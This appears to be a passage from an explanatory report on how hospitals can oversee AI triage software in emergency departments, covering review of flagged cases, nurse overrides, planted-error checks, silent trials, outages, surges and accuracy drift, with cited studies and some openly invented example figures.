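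On these invented figures, reviewing everyone corrects about three more errors a day, and each additional correction takes roughly 165 minutes of nursing time. The actual time per correction could be higher, since a nurse may be less alert on her 190th review than on her tenth.

Real flags can miss an even larger share of errors. In a simulation in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, software made 222 errors in 1,000 predictions and flagged 235 of them for human review. If the reviewers had corrected every error they saw, 141 errors would have remained.

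*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested selective review on emergency triage records. The model undertriaged 9.6% of patients, meaning it gave them a less urgent level than the recorded one. When it deferred the 20% of cases it was least certain about, it still undertriaged 4.7% of the rest. In the 200-patient department, a nurse would spend two hours reviewing 40 people, and seven or eight undertriaged patients a day would go unreviewed. Not all of them would be in danger, because some recorded levels are wrong.

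The researchers made the model more cautious by penalising undertriage five times as heavily as overtriage, instead of penalising both equally. Undertriage fell from 13.0% to 8.0%, but overtriage rose from 12.6% to 18.5%. For every 200 arrivals, that means 10 fewer people undertriaged and about 12 more overtriaged.

The man with indigestion shows why flags miss some errors. His normal vital signs fit a harmless complaint, so nothing in his record suggests that the software should be uncertain. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) found in *ELICITED* that most of the language models they could assess were at least as confident when they severely undertriaged a patient as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made such errors, which makes flags more useful. Newer models may be better suited to selective review, but a hospital would have to test this on its own patients.

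A flag sensitive enough to be fairly safe might save little work. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested AI on text messages from patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes. The most sensitive of the set-ups they recommended sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and still missed 5 hazards. A less sensitive one sent 729 and missed 12. At the same rates, the 200-patient department would need about 527 minutes of review a day with the first set-up and 437 with the second. Short messages contain less information than a triage record with vital signs, so a flag at the triage desk could do better.

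Hospitals can also review cases in which the nurse and the software disagree. This doesn't save the first nurse any time, because she still has to rate everyone, and it adds work for a second clinician. In one breast-screening trial, replacing a radiologist with AI halved the number of independent readings but increased the number of disagreements to settle by 38%. Reviewing disagreements also doesn't catch mistakes that the nurse and the software share, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out in a study of eye photographs. If both give the sweating man a 3, nobody reviews his case.

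As a compromise, a hospital can give every unflagged patient a 30-second look and every flagged patient a three-minute review. If 24 of 200 arrivals are flagged, this takes 160 minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to notice that a patient is sweating or struggling to breathe, but not to go through their medication list.

### Letting patients ask for a person

Patients can ask for a person long after the software has rated them, so this arrangement helps catch changes in their condition while they wait. It also takes little staff time. If 10 of the 200 daily patients ask and each gets a three-minute review, the nurse spends half an hour a day on them.

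There is little direct evidence on how often such requests reveal a wrong triage level. The man who believes he has indigestion has no reason to ask, and people who are confused or can't use the screen may be unable to. The option works better alongside another check than on its own.

### What the nurse needs

The nurse needs enough time to review patients during the busiest hour, not just on average. If each review takes three minutes, 200 patients arriving evenly over 24 hours require 25 minutes of review per hour, but 20 patients arriving in one hour require the full hour. A rushed nurse may rely more on the software, as pathology experts under time pressure did in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

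Teaching staff about AI in general may not help much. The review of AI-assisted decisions cites studies in which knowing more about AI either made no difference to clinicians' decisions or made them worse. Practising with wrong AI advice seems more promising. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberate errors, and a pause whenever the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. For example, a triage nurse could assess an actor who is sweating while the screen shows triage level 3, a less urgent rating than the symptoms call for.

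She also needs information that the software lacks, so she should be where she can see, touch and question the patient. She should check that the triage record is right, because it varies with who asks the questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a similar effect in an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with the same AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator.

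The nurse must be able to change the level in one step, without a supervisor's approval, and the change must move the patient in the queue. European law will require overseers to have this kind of authority. Managers shouldn't punish a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. Recording the reason should take seconds, and one word, "sweating", would be enough here.

Somebody must also be free to act on the nurse's decision. If the nurse moves the man from level 3 to level 2 but nobody can do an ECG, he is hardly safer. For each shift, the hospital should name the person who does urgent ECGs and the doctor who responds when a nurse raises a patient's triage level.

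### How to tell whether the check works

A hospital can start with a silent trial, in which the software rates real patients but nurses don't see the results. Comparing the software's and the nurses' ratings with what happened to the patients shows how well each does alone. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* reports that published rates of wrong triage levels range from 14.5% to 33%, so the hospital also needs the local baseline that the trial provides.

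A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to the advice. To find out, Brown and colleagues propose comparing three groups of patients: one in which every patient gets a recommendation, one in which the software hides doubtful recommendations, and one with no recommendations.

Once the software is in use, the hospital should measure undertriage separately for groups such as older patients, people who need an interpreter and people with incomplete records, because an average can hide a poor result for one group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* tested a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The method met that target overall, but in one group of patients the set included the right answer only 82% of the time.

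To learn whether overrides are right, the hospital should record the nurse's first triage level, the software's level and the final level, much as the thyroid review recommends. If the nurse sees the software's recommendation first, the nurse's level is not independent. With all three levels, reviewers can count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. They should also sample cases without an override to find software errors that nurses accepted.

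The override rate alone says little. The invented figures below assume that nurses override only wrong ratings.

| Per 100 patients | Good software, attentive nurses | Poor software, inattentive nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings by the software | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong ratings that nurses override | 3 | 3 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong ratings left | 1 | 12 |

A manager who sees only the 3% can't distinguish the two departments. *SimClinician* (2025) reports that the way software presents its advice affects how often clinicians override it, so the rate can also change when the software's accuracy and the nurses' attention stay the same.

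A hospital can tell the two departments apart by planting errors. If it shows nurses 20 wrong ratings, the attentive nurses should catch about 15 and the inattentive ones about 4. The test should use actors or old records, because a planted error in a real patient's record could delay care. Twenty cases are too few to judge an individual nurse, because one who catches 15 could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 50% to 90%. Nurses who know they are taking a test may also be more careful than usual.

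For patients who ask for a person, the hospital should measure how long it takes for someone to come and how their total wait compares with that of other patients at the same triage level. It should also count the patients who ask and then give up.

### Outages, surges and drift

The effect of an outage depends on the arrangement. If software can only raise the urgency level a nurse assigns, that level still stands when the software stops. If nurses review only flagged patients, a flagging failure could leave every patient unchecked, so the system should send every patient to a nurse whenever a rating or flag is missing. The screen should show "no rating available" instead of a blank, which a nurse could mistake for reassurance.

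An outage also slows triage. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) reports that automated systems cut the average triage assessment from 8.5 minutes to 5.2. At those speeds, a nurse can triage about 11 patients an hour with the software and 7 without it. If ten patients arrive every hour, one nurse can keep up until the software fails, then falls behind by about three patients an hour. The hospital therefore needs a second nurse who can come to the desk at once.

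A hospital also needs a recent copy of the waiting list that doesn't depend on the network. The copy should show each patient's level and arrival time so that staff can continue on paper. When the software returns, staff should enter the levels they assigned by hand and check any that the software would change, so that no patient loses their place unnoticed.

In a surge, nurses may not have time to check every patient properly, even if the software works perfectly. If 25 patients arrive in an hour, three-minute reviews take 75 minutes. The hospital should decide beforehand when to call another nurse and when to switch to 30-second looks for unflagged patients. Otherwise, a nurse under pressure may start confirming every result without reviewing it.

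Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or hospital routines change, is harder to notice. It can add to nurses' work while making the unreviewed ratings less reliable. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a skin-lesion model on images from a new source. The share of cases it didn't handle automatically rose from 68% to 88%, but its accuracy on the rest still fell from 97.9% to 93.0%. A similar 20-point rise in flags at the triage desk would give nurses 40 more patients and two more hours of review each day.

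A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to investigate the software as well as to add staff. Some programs can also withhold a prediction when a patient differs too much from those in their training data, as a sepsis model did in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. But Brown and colleagues warn that when doubtful predictions are hidden, staff may learn to trust whatever still appears, including wrong predictions that an outdated filter lets through.

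Regular audits can find drift that the flags miss. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* describes a triage team that compares triage charts with patients' outcomes every month. A hospital could do the same for the software and set in advance the undertriage rate at which it will return to manual triage.

Manual triage takes practice. The same department gives its triage staff 120 hours of theory and 100 hours of supervised work, far more than it could fit into an outage. Nurses who always rate patients before seeing the software's triage level keep practising, but those who review only flagged cases need regular shifts without the software. The hospital could also switch the software off for an hour on a quiet morning, with extra staff present, to check whether the nurses can find the paper forms and keep every patient's place in the queue.
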